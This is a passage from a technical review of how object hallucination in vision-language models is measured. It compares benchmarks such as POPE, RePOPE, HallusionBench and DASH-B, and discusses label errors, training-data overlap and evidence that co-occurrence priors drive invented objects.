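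Scores also depend on the share of questions that ask about absent objects. When Kaul and colleagues extended POPE to ask about all 80 MSCOCO categories in each of 5,000 images, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9 to 58.7 percent and its F1 from 86.1 to 69.7. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. But part of the drop occurs because most categories are absent from any given photograph, so a full list gives the model many more chances to say yes wrongly. If only 5 of the 100 objects in the example were present, the same model, with the same recall and false-yes rate, would have a precision of 14 percent instead of 75. POPE's figure is more relevant when a person asks about one likely object, and the extended version's is more relevant when software runs through a long checklist.

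### Pairs of images with opposite answers

A correct yes doesn't show that the model detected the object in the image. Most kitchens with an island have stools, so a model could answer yes to a question about stools just by recognizing the kitchen. One way to test this is to remove the stools from the image and ask again. *AutoHallusion* (2024) includes this case, and GPT-4V answered that the bar stools were still there.

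*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around such comparisons. It has 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes-or-no questions. The images include charts, maps, posters, optical illusions and video frames, so the benchmark tests whether a model uses the image at all, and only some of the questions concern invented objects. One edited map of the United States swaps Delaware and Arizona. Without a map, GPT-4V correctly said which state was farther north, and it gave the same answer when shown the edited map, even though that map showed the opposite.

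The main score is pair accuracy, which gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly for every version}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A yes-or-no question can be asked about two versions of an image, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so its ordinary accuracy is 50 percent. Its pair accuracy, which counts only pairs where both answers are right, is zero. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. In HallusionBench, many questions have more than two versions, and random guessing scores 15.6 percent.

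LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.1 percent of the individual questions correctly, about the same as random guessing (46.0 percent), but its pair accuracy was only 9.5 percent. Random guessing would have done better on pairs because it sometimes gives different answers within a pair. LLaVA-1.5's yes rate was 27 percentage points above the true share of yes answers, and about three quarters of its mistakes were yes answers to questions whose answer was no. GPT-4V was less biased toward yes, with a gap of 7 points. It got 67.6 percent of individual questions and 31.4 percent of pairs right. Both models date from 2023.

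Other teams have applied the idea to objects alone. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 MSCOCO photographs and made a copy of each with a black patch over one object. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 said yes for 95.4 percent of the objects in the originals, but correctly said no for only 49.0 percent of the patched copies. Its pair accuracy was therefore between 44 and 49 percent, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 72.2 percent. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL correctly said no for 94.2 percent of the hidden objects, while the 72-billion-parameter version did so for 64.2 percent.

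A black patch hides the object but may also suggest that something is behind it. *BEAF* (2024) instead erases objects from POPE's 500 images, which gives 1,727 edited versions. Erasing can leave shadows and loose parts behind, and a leftover tail is good evidence of a cat, so people had to check the edited images by hand. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) also combined automatic editing with manual filtering, and kept 1,387 altered versions of 757 photographs.

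The problem persists in newer open models. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) edited POPE images that contained the object being asked about. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered yes for 96 percent of the original images. It answered yes for 90 percent when a black mask covered exactly the object's pixels, and for 74 percent when a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings. The exact mask preserves the object's outline, so a yes may be a reasonable inference from the silhouette. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a fairer test. Qwen3-VL then answered yes in 35 percent of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 63 percent. Those answers were all wrong, assuming the image editor left no trace of the original object.

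Lan and colleagues also deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. Removing three quarters of them lowered the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and a small Qwen3 model by only about 3 percent. With no image, every model they tested fell to near chance. So the models use the image, but a coarse version is enough for most of POPE's questions. The remaining tokens may also contain information from the patches whose tokens were deleted, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches.

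The yes-or-no format can hide guessing. When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as a third option, six of seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11 percent of the time.

### Several objects in one question

POPE asks about one object at a time and names it. Real requests often don't name the objects, as when a cook asks a model to list the utensils on a counter. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the difference this can make. GPT-4V correctly found a whisk to the left of a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but it reported a fork when it had to name several marked objects at once.

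The ROPE benchmark (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation) marks five objects in an image with red boxes. The model must name each object from a list of 50 categories, either in one reply or in five separate ones. Because the answers are category names rather than yes or no, a preference for yes can't raise the score.

Most models were less accurate when naming five objects at once than when naming one. On images outside its training data, the largest LLaVA-1.6 model named 51.7 percent of randomly chosen objects correctly one at a time, and 29.3 percent in groups of five. When the five objects belonged to different categories, its accuracy fell from 30.8 to 17.7 percent. GPT-4o was an exception, with 63.5 percent for single objects and 63.3 percent for groups. Some of the weakest models scored close to zero, partly because they couldn't follow the required answer format, a problem that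 has little to do with vision.

When all the boxes held the same kind of object and the experimenters filled in the correct name for each earlier box, LLaVA models named more than 90 percent of the objects correctly. To test whether the models were recognising objects or repeating the previous answer, Chen and colleagues used images in which the first four boxes held one kind of object and the fifth held another. Accuracy on the fifth box dropped to nearly zero, although the models recognised the same objects 23 percent of the time when asked about them alone and 19 percent when they came first in the group. Almost every wrong answer repeated the earlier name, so the text of the earlier answers had overridden the image.

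This is strong evidence of a shortcut through text, but it isn't quite a measure of invented objects. ROPE counts every wrong name, even when the named object appears elsewhere in the image. If four boxes hold apples and the model calls the pear in the fifth box an apple, ROPE counts an error, but CHAIR would count no hallucination because there are apples in the picture.

### Do yes-or-no tests and caption metrics agree?

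Yes-or-no questions and caption metrics can each miss errors that the other catches. POPE's questions cover at most 12 of MSCOCO's 80 categories per image, so they miss any other object a model might hallucinate. A caption metric checks only the objects mentioned in the caption. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes at the back of a moving car and mentioned no traffic light. When asked whether there was a traffic light, it wrongly said yes and said the man's car was near it.

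Li, Du and colleagues found that models' yes-or-no answers mostly matched their captions, which they took as support for POPE. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. However, InstructBLIP's captions in these tests averaged about eight words, too short to include many doubtful objects. The 10 percent contradiction rate that Sun, Atarashi and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 came from full descriptions, where hallucination is more common.

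In the 2023 comparison of five models, InstructBLIP ranked first and MiniGPT-4 second on both POPE and CHAIR_s for short captions. POPE barely distinguished the other three because they answered yes to almost every question, but their CHAIR_s scores ranged from 15.0 to 32.7 percent.

Kaul and colleagues compared 11 models on POPE and on their own benchmark of free descriptions, THRONE. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when the yes-or-no test covered all 80 categories. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.2 could easily reflect no relation or a moderate one, but the result does rule out using a POPE ranking in place of a ranking on descriptions.

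Results from two LLaVA models suggest a reason for the disagreement. LLaVA-1.5 beat its predecessor, LLaVA-1.3, on POPE by 86.1 to 73.0 percent F1, but did worse on THRONE, where precision fell from 79.9 to 69.9 percent. The older model's POPE precision and recall imply that it answered yes to about 85 percent of the questions. Answering yes too often lowers a model's score only on yes-or-no questions. In free descriptions, where the models chose which objects to mention, LLaVA-1.3 invented fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5.

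The choice of summary score can also make the tests seem to disagree more than they do. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before answering. Precision on THRONE rose from 69.9 to 86.1 percent, while F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. But POPE precision rose from 81.9 to 89.8 percent and recall fell from 90.8 to 83.7, which means that the false-yes rate dropped from about 20 to 10 percent. Hallucination roughly halved on both tests, but F1 on POPE barely changed because the model also confirmed fewer of the objects that were present.

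Caption scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, which can change the length of the reply. Yan and colleagues found that one version of InstructBLIP wrote 81 words on average for "Describe the image." and 11 for "Provide a description of the image." The shorter replies lowered its CHAIR score on AMBER's images from 8.5 to 3.1 percent. The researchers also had people check the models' responses for anything that contradicted the image. The human results correlated at 0.96 with POPE accuracy, 0.88 with AMBER's CHAIR score and 0.68 with OpenCHAIR. The caption scores correlated less partly because people also counted wrong colours and positions.

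No single measure has become standard, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and researchers commonly report CHAIR and POPE together. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) also uses HallusionBench, which makes it harder to mistake a remedy that merely shortens captions or makes a model answer "no" more often for one that improves its vision.

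## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

By early 2025, many open models scored close to 90 percent on POPE, and the best five were within a point of one another. At that level, labelling errors in the benchmark can matter more than the models' mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured these errors in *RePOPE* by relabelling POPE's 500 MSCOCO photographs.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Two people looked at each photograph and agreed on whether the object in the question was visible, absent or ambiguous. Of the questions POPE labels yes, 9.3 percent should have been labeled no and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. The no labels were more accurate, with 1.7 percent wrong and 4.3 percent ambiguous. Most of the wrong yes labels involved lookalikes. For example, MSCOCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. The wrong no labels involved objects that are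 easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Many ambiguous cases depend on how the object is defined, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Yan and colleagues separately audited a sample of POPE and found 16 percent of it invalid. This is close to Neuhaus and Hein's figures, which imply that 14.5 percent of all labels are wrong or ambiguous.

A model that answered every clear question correctly would still disagree with every wrong label, so its F1 on POPE could not exceed about 94 percent. If it also disagreed with the label on every ambiguous question, its F1 would be 84 percent. All 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored between 85.7 and 90.1 percent, so their F1 scores alone can't distinguish any of them from a model that never makes a clear mistake.

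Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If a model gets a share *e* of the questions wrong, a share *r* of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, then the model and the labels disagree on a share

$$d = e(1-r) + r(1-e)$$

The first term counts real mistakes, and the second counts correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, a model that gets 20 percent of questions wrong has a measured error rate of 23 percent, about a sixth of which comes from label errors. For a model that gets only 2 percent wrong, the measured rate is 6.8 percent, and almost three quarters of that comes from label errors.

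Model errors and annotation errors aren't independent, because a model can make the same mistake as the annotators and get credit for it. RePOPE corrects POPE's wrong labels and drops its ambiguous questions, which changes the model rankings considerably.

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | Yes rate on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 46.0% |
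| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 41.2% |

The models that fell after the labels were corrected were the ones that answered yes most often. A wrong yes label rewards a model for reporting an object that isn't there, so these models had gained the most from the errors. On the random version of POPE, correcting the labels raised InternVL2.5-26B's count of false yes answers from 60 to 111, and the count nearly doubled for most other models too.

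Wrong labels can also hide part of a remedy's benefit. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, had earlier corrected labels in POPE's random version, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.8 to 91.2 percent. Their remedy, in which copies of a model debate the answer, improved GPT-4o by 2.1 points on the original labels and by 3.3 points on the corrected ones.

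Not all researchers have switched to the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses RePOPE for the MSCOCO part of the benchmark, while *ESC* (2026) describes the original 9,000 questions. Two POPE scores from the same year may therefore be based on different labels.

### Searching for pictures that mislead models

Better labels don't make POPE's questions harder. Many models still answer more than 90 percent of RePOPE's questions correctly, for both present and absent objects, and the questions cover only 80 common categories. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) instead searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that make a model report an object that isn't there.

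The search takes one model and one object at a time. Suppose the model is PaliGemma and the object is a leopard. A language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest a leopard without containing one. One version of DASH uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other gives them to an image generator and adjusts the generator's input until PaliGemma says it can see a leopard and a separate object detector finds none. It does so by minimising

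$$L = -\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}) - \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{leopard} \mid \text{image})\bigr)$$

The first term falls as PaliGemma becomes more confident that it sees a leopard. The second rises if the generator simply draws one.

The software then retrieves 20 real images for each of these queries. It keeps an image if PaliGemma answers yes and the detector's confidence is below 0.1. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones, tests them in the same way and groups those that pass into clusters. A cluster of similar misleading images points to a systematic error, whereas a single one could be an accident.

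Augustin and colleagues tested three models on 380 objects and found about 950,000 images, grouped into more than 19,000 clusters, in which a model reported an object that wasn't there. Some of the errors are easy to understand, such as reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides. Others are stranger, such as PaliGemma reporting leopards in pictures of beads and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. Rare objects produced more errors than common ones, so a benchmark limited to common categories will tend to miss these errors.

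The search relies on the detector to confirm that an object is absent, so the researchers checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's images by hand. The object was present in 5.2 percent, and 7.8 percent were ambiguous. They then checked the 137 PaliGemma answers that POPE had counted as hallucinations. The object was present in 25.5 percent of these cases and another 22.6 percent were ambiguous, so only about half were clear errors.

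DASH-B is a fixed benchmark that asks about 70 objects. It has 1,341 images without the object in question and a similar number with it. Two people confirmed each absence. POPE chooses absent objects by how common they are or how often they appear with objects in the image, whereas DASH-B uses only object-free images that had already misled two strong open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Augustin and colleagues leave those two models out of the results because the selection guarantees that they fail on every image without the object.

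| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | False-yes rate on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 86.3% | 23.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6% | 77.5% | 42.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7% | 75.1% | 39.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8% | 74.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 88.8% | 68.9% | 59.1% |
| Ovis2-4B | 90.3% | 64.8% | 69.0% |

Ovis2-4B, which ranked first on RePOPE, wrongly reported the object in 69 percent of the DASH-B images that don't contain it. That rate doesn't estimate how often the model would err on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose images that mislead models. The selection may also favour models that differ from the two used to choose the images, which could explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead. The published scores cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

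DASH-B can show improvements that POPE doesn't. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on other images from their search, its false-yes rate on DASH-B improved from about 74 to 54 percent, but its POPE accuracy fell from 87.2 to 86.4 percent.

### Test images in the training data

A benchmark's images may have been in a model's training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared LLaVA's training data with more than 20 benchmarks in *LMMs-Eval*. Their software converts each image into 32 codes and flags two images that share eight codes in a row, or about a quarter of the picture. MSCOCO's 2014 images were among those with more than 20 percent overlap, although the method also flags pictures that are only similar. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) reports that InternVL2's training data includes MSCOCO captions, and lists possible overlap for LLaVA-1.5 and several other models.

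Developers can easily train on these benchmarks' test images without noticing, because MSCOCO changed its data splits in 2017. POPE and the usual CHAIR test draw on the 2014 validation set, but the 2017 release moved most of those images into its training set. A model trained on the 2017 training set will therefore have seen many of the test images, even if it never saw POPE's questions.

A model can score lower on images it saw in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues built their black-patch test from MSCOCO training images, then made a second version from images that LLaVA-1.5 had not seen. The model had a higher F1 on the unseen images. It may have learned which objects belonged in the familiar photographs and kept reporting them after they were covered. If so, the same memory could raise its scores on unedited photographs, where the objects are still visible.

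The same team asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe images from its own training data. The training captions contained almost no invented objects, but the model's new captions contained many. So training on an image doesn't guarantee a correct description of it, and contamination could raise or lower a score, depending on the test.

### Prompts and answer parsing

Augustin and colleagues asked the models their questions in 11 wordings. Two LLaVA-NeXT models wrongly answered yes about 80 percent of the time on average, and the rate varied by about 7 points between wordings. PaliGemma averaged 72 percent and varied by 19 points. Its rate was only 31 percent for "Is [object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training, so a benchmark that used only that wording would have missed most of these errors.

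Scores also depend on how the scoring software reads the answers. In the DASH study, GPT-4o-mini gave a valid yes or no for only 77.5 percent of POPE's images, so its score depends heavily on how the software treats the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. Some developers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, while others require it to write the correct letter, so the same model can pass one test and fail the other. *DreamRealm* (2026) passes unclear yes-or-no replies on AMBER to a judge model.

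Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's name what its score measures. The AMBER score in *DreamRealm* gives equal weight to existence, attributes and relations, so only a third of it concerns invented objects. The HallusionBench score in *DreamRealm* is accuracy on individual questions. In the original HallusionBench study, GPT-4V's accuracy on individual questions was more than twice its pair accuracy.

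Such choices probably explain some of the differences between papers. *DEEPO* (2026) reports a POPE score of 82.1 for InternVL2.5-8B, with a margin of 0.6, while Neuhaus and Hein measured 89.2 percent accuracy and 89.7 percent F1 on the original labels. This gap of about 7 points is larger than the improvement *DEEPO* reports for its training method, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 81.3 to 85.8. An improvement of that size can be interpreted only if both scores come from the same set-up.

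### Judge models and repeated runs

Judge models are much more reliable at grading answers about whether objects are present than at finding hallucinated passages in a text. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-Flash to grade such answers. People who couldn't see its verdicts graded 200 of the same responses and agreed with it 95.5 percent of the time. In *HalluScope* (2026), GPT-5 averaged an F1 of 52 percent at finding hallucinated passages, about the same as GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 59 percent.

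Asking a judge model for a numerical score is also less reliable than asking it to check a fact. Yan and colleagues found that the scores GPT-4o gave on MMHal-Bench correlated at 0.75 with human evaluations across models, and at 0.88 with its own scores when they repeated the test. On GAVIE, another benchmark that uses judge scores, Otter moved from outside the top five to third place in a second run.

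Yan and colleagues then built their own benchmark, HQH, with 4,000 questions about images. The judge first decides whether the main answer matches a reference, then counts any extra claims that contradict the image. The correlations rose to 0.96 with human evaluations and 0.998 between runs. Yan and colleagues also designed the quality checks that HQH passed, so an outside replication would be useful. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, hallucinated in 37 percent of its answers, but that figure also includes other errors, such as wrong colours and positions.

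Consistency between runs doesn't make a score accurate. POPE's results barely change when researchers repeat the test, but neither do its wrong labels. Repeated runs on the same images also can't show how much a score depends on which images the benchmark happens to contain. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the usual 95 percent margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of 10 points either way on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, and 4.4 points on a CHAIR_s test of 500 images. One version of POPE has 3,000 questions, so a score of 90 percent has a margin of only about 1.1 points, or somewhat more because six questions share each image. The margin for the difference between two models is often smaller when both answer the same questions, since hard images affect both.

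### The latest published scores

Developers' choice of hallucination benchmarks has narrowed. *InternVL3* (2025) reported POPE, MMHal-Bench and a relations test called CRPE alongside HallusionBench. In the February 2026 comparisons for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the general image-question results include HallusionBench but not POPE. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* page gives these scores:

| Model | HallusionBench score |
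|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 71.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.1 |

The scores come from the developer of the top model, and companies have since released stronger models. The first and last models are 7.3 points apart, and changing a single setting can make as large a difference. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), GPT-5 mini scored 63.2 with high reasoning effort and 55.9 with minimal effort. Larger models don't always score higher, either. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page lists 70.0 for that model and 67.6 for its 122-billion-parameter relative.

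Only some of HallusionBench's questions test for invented objects, so its ranking of models may not hold for object hallucination. In the object-existence tests of *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 14.5 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 22.0 percent, the reverse of their order on HallusionBench. GPT-5 hallucinated 14.0 percent of the time, so two updates brought no improvement on this measure.

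### What a score near the ceiling shows

A score near 90 percent on POPE rules out some serious failures, such as ignoring the image or answering yes to everything. It also shows that a model can usually tell whether a common object is in an everyday photograph when asked directly.

A high POPE score is weak evidence that a model will handle less familiar objects and misleading scenes well. PaliGemma2-3B correctly rejected 97.3 percent of the absent objects on POPE but only 40.9 percent on DASH-B. A model with a high score can also still make many errors when software uses it to check for a long list of objects, most of which are absent.

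Small differences near the ceiling are weak evidence that one model is better than another. A drop from 90 to 89 percent could come from more hallucinations, or from the model giving correct answers where it used to match wrong labels.

### What a sound evaluation would report

A team claiming that its remedy reduces object hallucination should score yes-or-no answers against corrected labels, explain how it handled ambiguous questions, and report false yes answers and missed objects separately. A harder test such as DASH-B would show whether the improvement extends beyond common objects. Descriptions need a separate test that reports recall and description length alongside the number of invented objects. *DO-Bench* (2026) likewise concludes that no single aggregate score reliably characterises object hallucination.

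The team should test the original and modified models with the same prompts, image resolution, reasoning effort and scoring software, and try several wordings of each question. The report should state how many replies the software couldn't interpret and how much the results varied across runs and images. If a model grades the answers, the report should name that model's version and compare a sample of its grades with those of people who haven't seen them. The team should also disclose any known overlap between the training and test images and, where possible, repeat the test on photographs taken after the model's training data was collected.

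## Do models name objects because they usually appear together?

To some extent they do. The objects that models invent are often ones that usually appear with those in the image, such as a chair beside a dining table. The common explanation is the language prior. The words "dining table" make "chair" likely before the model takes the image into account, and information from the image doesn't always override this. Several experiments support this explanation, but poor vision can produce the same pattern of errors.

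### How text can outweigh an image

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a real model. Suppose a photograph shows a dining table without chairs, and the model has already written "dining table". From the text alone, it gives a chair a probability of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The image favours absence by 4 to 1, which means that its visual evidence would be four times as likely without a chair as with one. The two combine by multiplication:

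$$\frac{p(\text{chair} \mid \text{text, image})}{p(\text{no chair} \mid \text{text, image})} = \frac{p(\text{chair} \mid \text{text})}{p(\text{no chair} \mid \text{text})} \times \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{chair, text})}{p(\text{image} \mid \text{no chair, text})}$$

This gives odds of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, so the chair still has a probability of 69 percent. If the text had made a chair only 20 percent likely, the same image would have lowered the probability to 6 percent.

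When an image is unclear, it is rational for a model to consider which objects usually appear together. If nine in ten dining tables have chairs, a chair is the better guess, and the model will be wrong about the unusual tables that have none. It will make more mistakes if its prior overstates how often the objects appear together, or if it gets too little information from the image.

So far the text has only set the starting odds. But a vision-language model mixes text and image in its layers, so the text could also change how the model processes the image. Suppose the words "dining table" weaken the visual evidence until it favours absence by only 2 to 1. The odds become 4.5 to 1, and the probability of a chair rises from 69 to 82 percent. Coupling adds this increase to the effect of the prior. To demonstrate coupling, researchers have to show that changing the text reduces the same image's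 influence on the answer. Most of the studies below show only that models favour likely objects.

### Comparing errors with an image model and a language model

Rohrbach and colleagues tested the explanation in 2018 by asking whether a captioning system's errors resembled the guesses of a model that had only the image or of one that had only the text. For the image side, they trained a classifier to predict which MSCOCO objects were present, using the same visual features as the captioning systems. For the text side, they trained a small language model on MSCOCO captions to predict each word from the words before it. Each object word *w* in a caption then gets two scores:

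$$\text{image consistency} = p(w \mid \text{image}) \qquad\qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ in the language model's predictions}}$$

The scores for a caption are averages over the objects it mentions. In one example, a system described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image had no fork. The classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table for the image. The language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl for the last word. The error therefore fits the language model's predictions much better than the classifier's.

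The researchers then removed parts of a captioning system called TopDown. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 7.5 percent in the full system to 9.5 percent without attention, and to 17.8 percent without attention or spatial image features. The versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors that matched the classifier's predictions, while those that hallucinated more made errors that a language model would predict. During one system's training, the early errors matched the language model's predictions and the later ones matched the classifier's, which suggests that the system learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image.

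This is good evidence that language statistics influence the errors, but it doesn't show that the prior was too strong. The versions with the least visual detail hallucinated most. In the dining table example, an image that gives no evidence either way leaves the probability of a chair at 90 percent, so even a reasonable prior would determine the answer.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues looked for the same influence in LLaVA-1.5. They had it caption an image, then calculated the probability it would have given each word of the caption without the image. Many probabilities barely changed, especially after the first words of a sentence. However, the model doesn't need an image to predict a word such as "of", and the earlier words of the caption already contain information from the image. If they include "dining table", the model still has that information after the image is removed. The result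 shows that the text was enough to predict many of the words, but not that the model had ignored the image when it began the caption.

The same researchers point out a language prior that has little to do with which objects appear together. LLaVA-1.5 usually opens with "This image features" and starts a later paragraph with "In addition to". The sentence then needs another object, even if the model has already named everything it can recognise.

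### Do the errors follow the training data?

If models learn from their training data which objects belong together, they should more often invent objects that are common in that data. Li, Du and colleagues checked this for four models from 2023, whose instruction data came mostly from MSCOCO. Between 42 and 55 percent of the invented objects belonged to the 10 most common MSCOCO categories. In images with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent belonged to the 10 categories that most often appear with one. Both results are well above the 12.5 percent expected if invented objects were spread evenly across MSCOCO's 80 categories. But common objects such as people and chairs appear with almost everything, so the two lists probably overlap, and the comparison can't show how much the pairing matters beyond the frequency of each object.

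*Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) uses a stricter count and finds a smaller effect. It counts an invented object only if it was the object that appeared most often in the training data with something the description had already mentioned. In the two cases it reports, 20 and 16 percent of invented objects met this condition. The rest may include objects that ranked second or third.

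*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gave each caption a co-occurrence score and found higher scores among captions with hallucinations. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the published formula adds up the links between each invented object and the other objects in the caption, so a caption with no invented objects automatically scores zero. The paper also proves, for a simplified model with two objects, that training on data where the two appear together less often reduces errors about the second.

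The most careful separation of pairing from frequency comes from Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "plate" appears in 2 percent of captions and "fork" in 1 percent. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.02 percent of captions. If they actually appear together in 0.2 percent, the pair is ten times as common as chance predicts, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10. Two rare words can therefore have a higher PMI than two common ones.

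Qu and Xie calculated PMI from the 400 million captions used to train a version of CLIP. They then generated 200,000 images, each combining an object that CLIP had to name with something else. CLIP's accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5 percent of pairs than for the bottom 5 percent. The researchers also pasted a small picture of a second object into real photographs. CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object again rose with the pair's PMI, with a gap of 10 percentage points.

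CLIP doesn't generate text, so a language model's biases can't explain these results. Its vision encoder learned which objects usually appear together from images and their captions. However, these tests measure failures to recognise an object among things it rarely appears with, which is different from naming an absent object when its usual companions are present. The result closest to hallucination comes from LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder. LLaVA tended to answer yes to questions about concepts that often appear together, whether or not yes was correct.

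### What happens when researchers change the pairings

Experiments that change which objects are paired are stronger evidence than correlations. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) altered the training captions of two captioning systems. In a caption about a person playing with a dog, for example, their software might replace "person" with "fork", so that the systems saw fewer familiar combinations. To make this possible, the researchers also gave the systems a list of the objects in each image and changed the list to match the caption.

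For UpDown, adding the list of objects reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 10.1 to 6.4 percent, and changing the pairings as well reduced it to 5.9 percent. For the other system, the list reduced the share from 9.1 to 7.1 percent, and the new pairings reduced it to 6.2 percent. In both cases, better information about the image therefore helped more than weakening the associations. Biten and colleagues estimate that their methods could lower the share to 2 to 3 percent at best, and attribute most of the remaining errors to faulty visual features.

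*Causal-HalBench* changes the test images instead. It replaces an object in a photograph with one that rarely appears in such a scene, then asks about objects that usually accompany the original but are absent from the image. If the original object was causing false yes answers, the swap should reduce them. In six of the nine models tested, accuracy on these absent objects rose by 1.5 percentage points or less. Accuracy rose most for Kimi-VL, whose false-yes rate fell from 24.8 to 14.6 percent.

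Some of the six models gave few false yes answers before the swap, so their rates could not fall much, but LLaVA-NeXT's rate fell only from 18.9 percent to 17.8 percent. The rest of the scene remains in the edited image and can still lead a model to answer that the missing object is there. The small changes therefore show that one companion object often has little effect, but they don't rule out a larger effect from the whole scene.

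The swap also made all nine models worse at recognising objects that were still visible, lowering accuracy by between 1.8 and 8.1 points. A model may have trouble recognising skis under a bear because skis usually appear with a person. Imperfect editing could also explain some of the drop.

Newer models still make many errors when an object's usual companion is missing from the image. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, erased one object from a common pair, such as the wheels from a skateboard, and asked about it in 12 ways. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 64.5 percent correctly, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B only 48.0 percent. But some questions assumed that the object was there, and others offered an absurd choice, such as whether the skateboard had "wheels or chicken wings". Accuracy averaged 57.8 percent on direct questions and 31.6 percent on the absurd choices, so wording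 accounts for part of the low scores. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) examines the influence of wording separately. *ReactBench* also has no matching set of images with an unlikely companion erased, so it can't show how many errors the pairing caused.

### Covering objects in familiar photographs

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem comes from what models learn from their training images. Their benchmark, POPEv2, applies the black-patch test to MSCOCO training images. Each covered object takes up 5 to 25 percent of the picture, so that it matters to the scene but leaves enough context around it. People checked that no part of the object was still visible.

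In one photograph, a woman and a girl sit in front of a laptop. After researchers covered the laptop, LLaVA-1.5 still answered that the image featured one, "with both a girl and a woman sitting in front of it". The people made a laptop plausible even though the model could no longer detect one.

Nine of the 11 models tested correctly answered "no" for fewer than 70 percent of the covered objects. The researchers conclude that models hallucinate more on images they have seen in training, but they compared seen and unseen images only for LLaVA-1.5. The other scores show that models have trouble with covered objects but don't show whether memory of the photographs is the cause.

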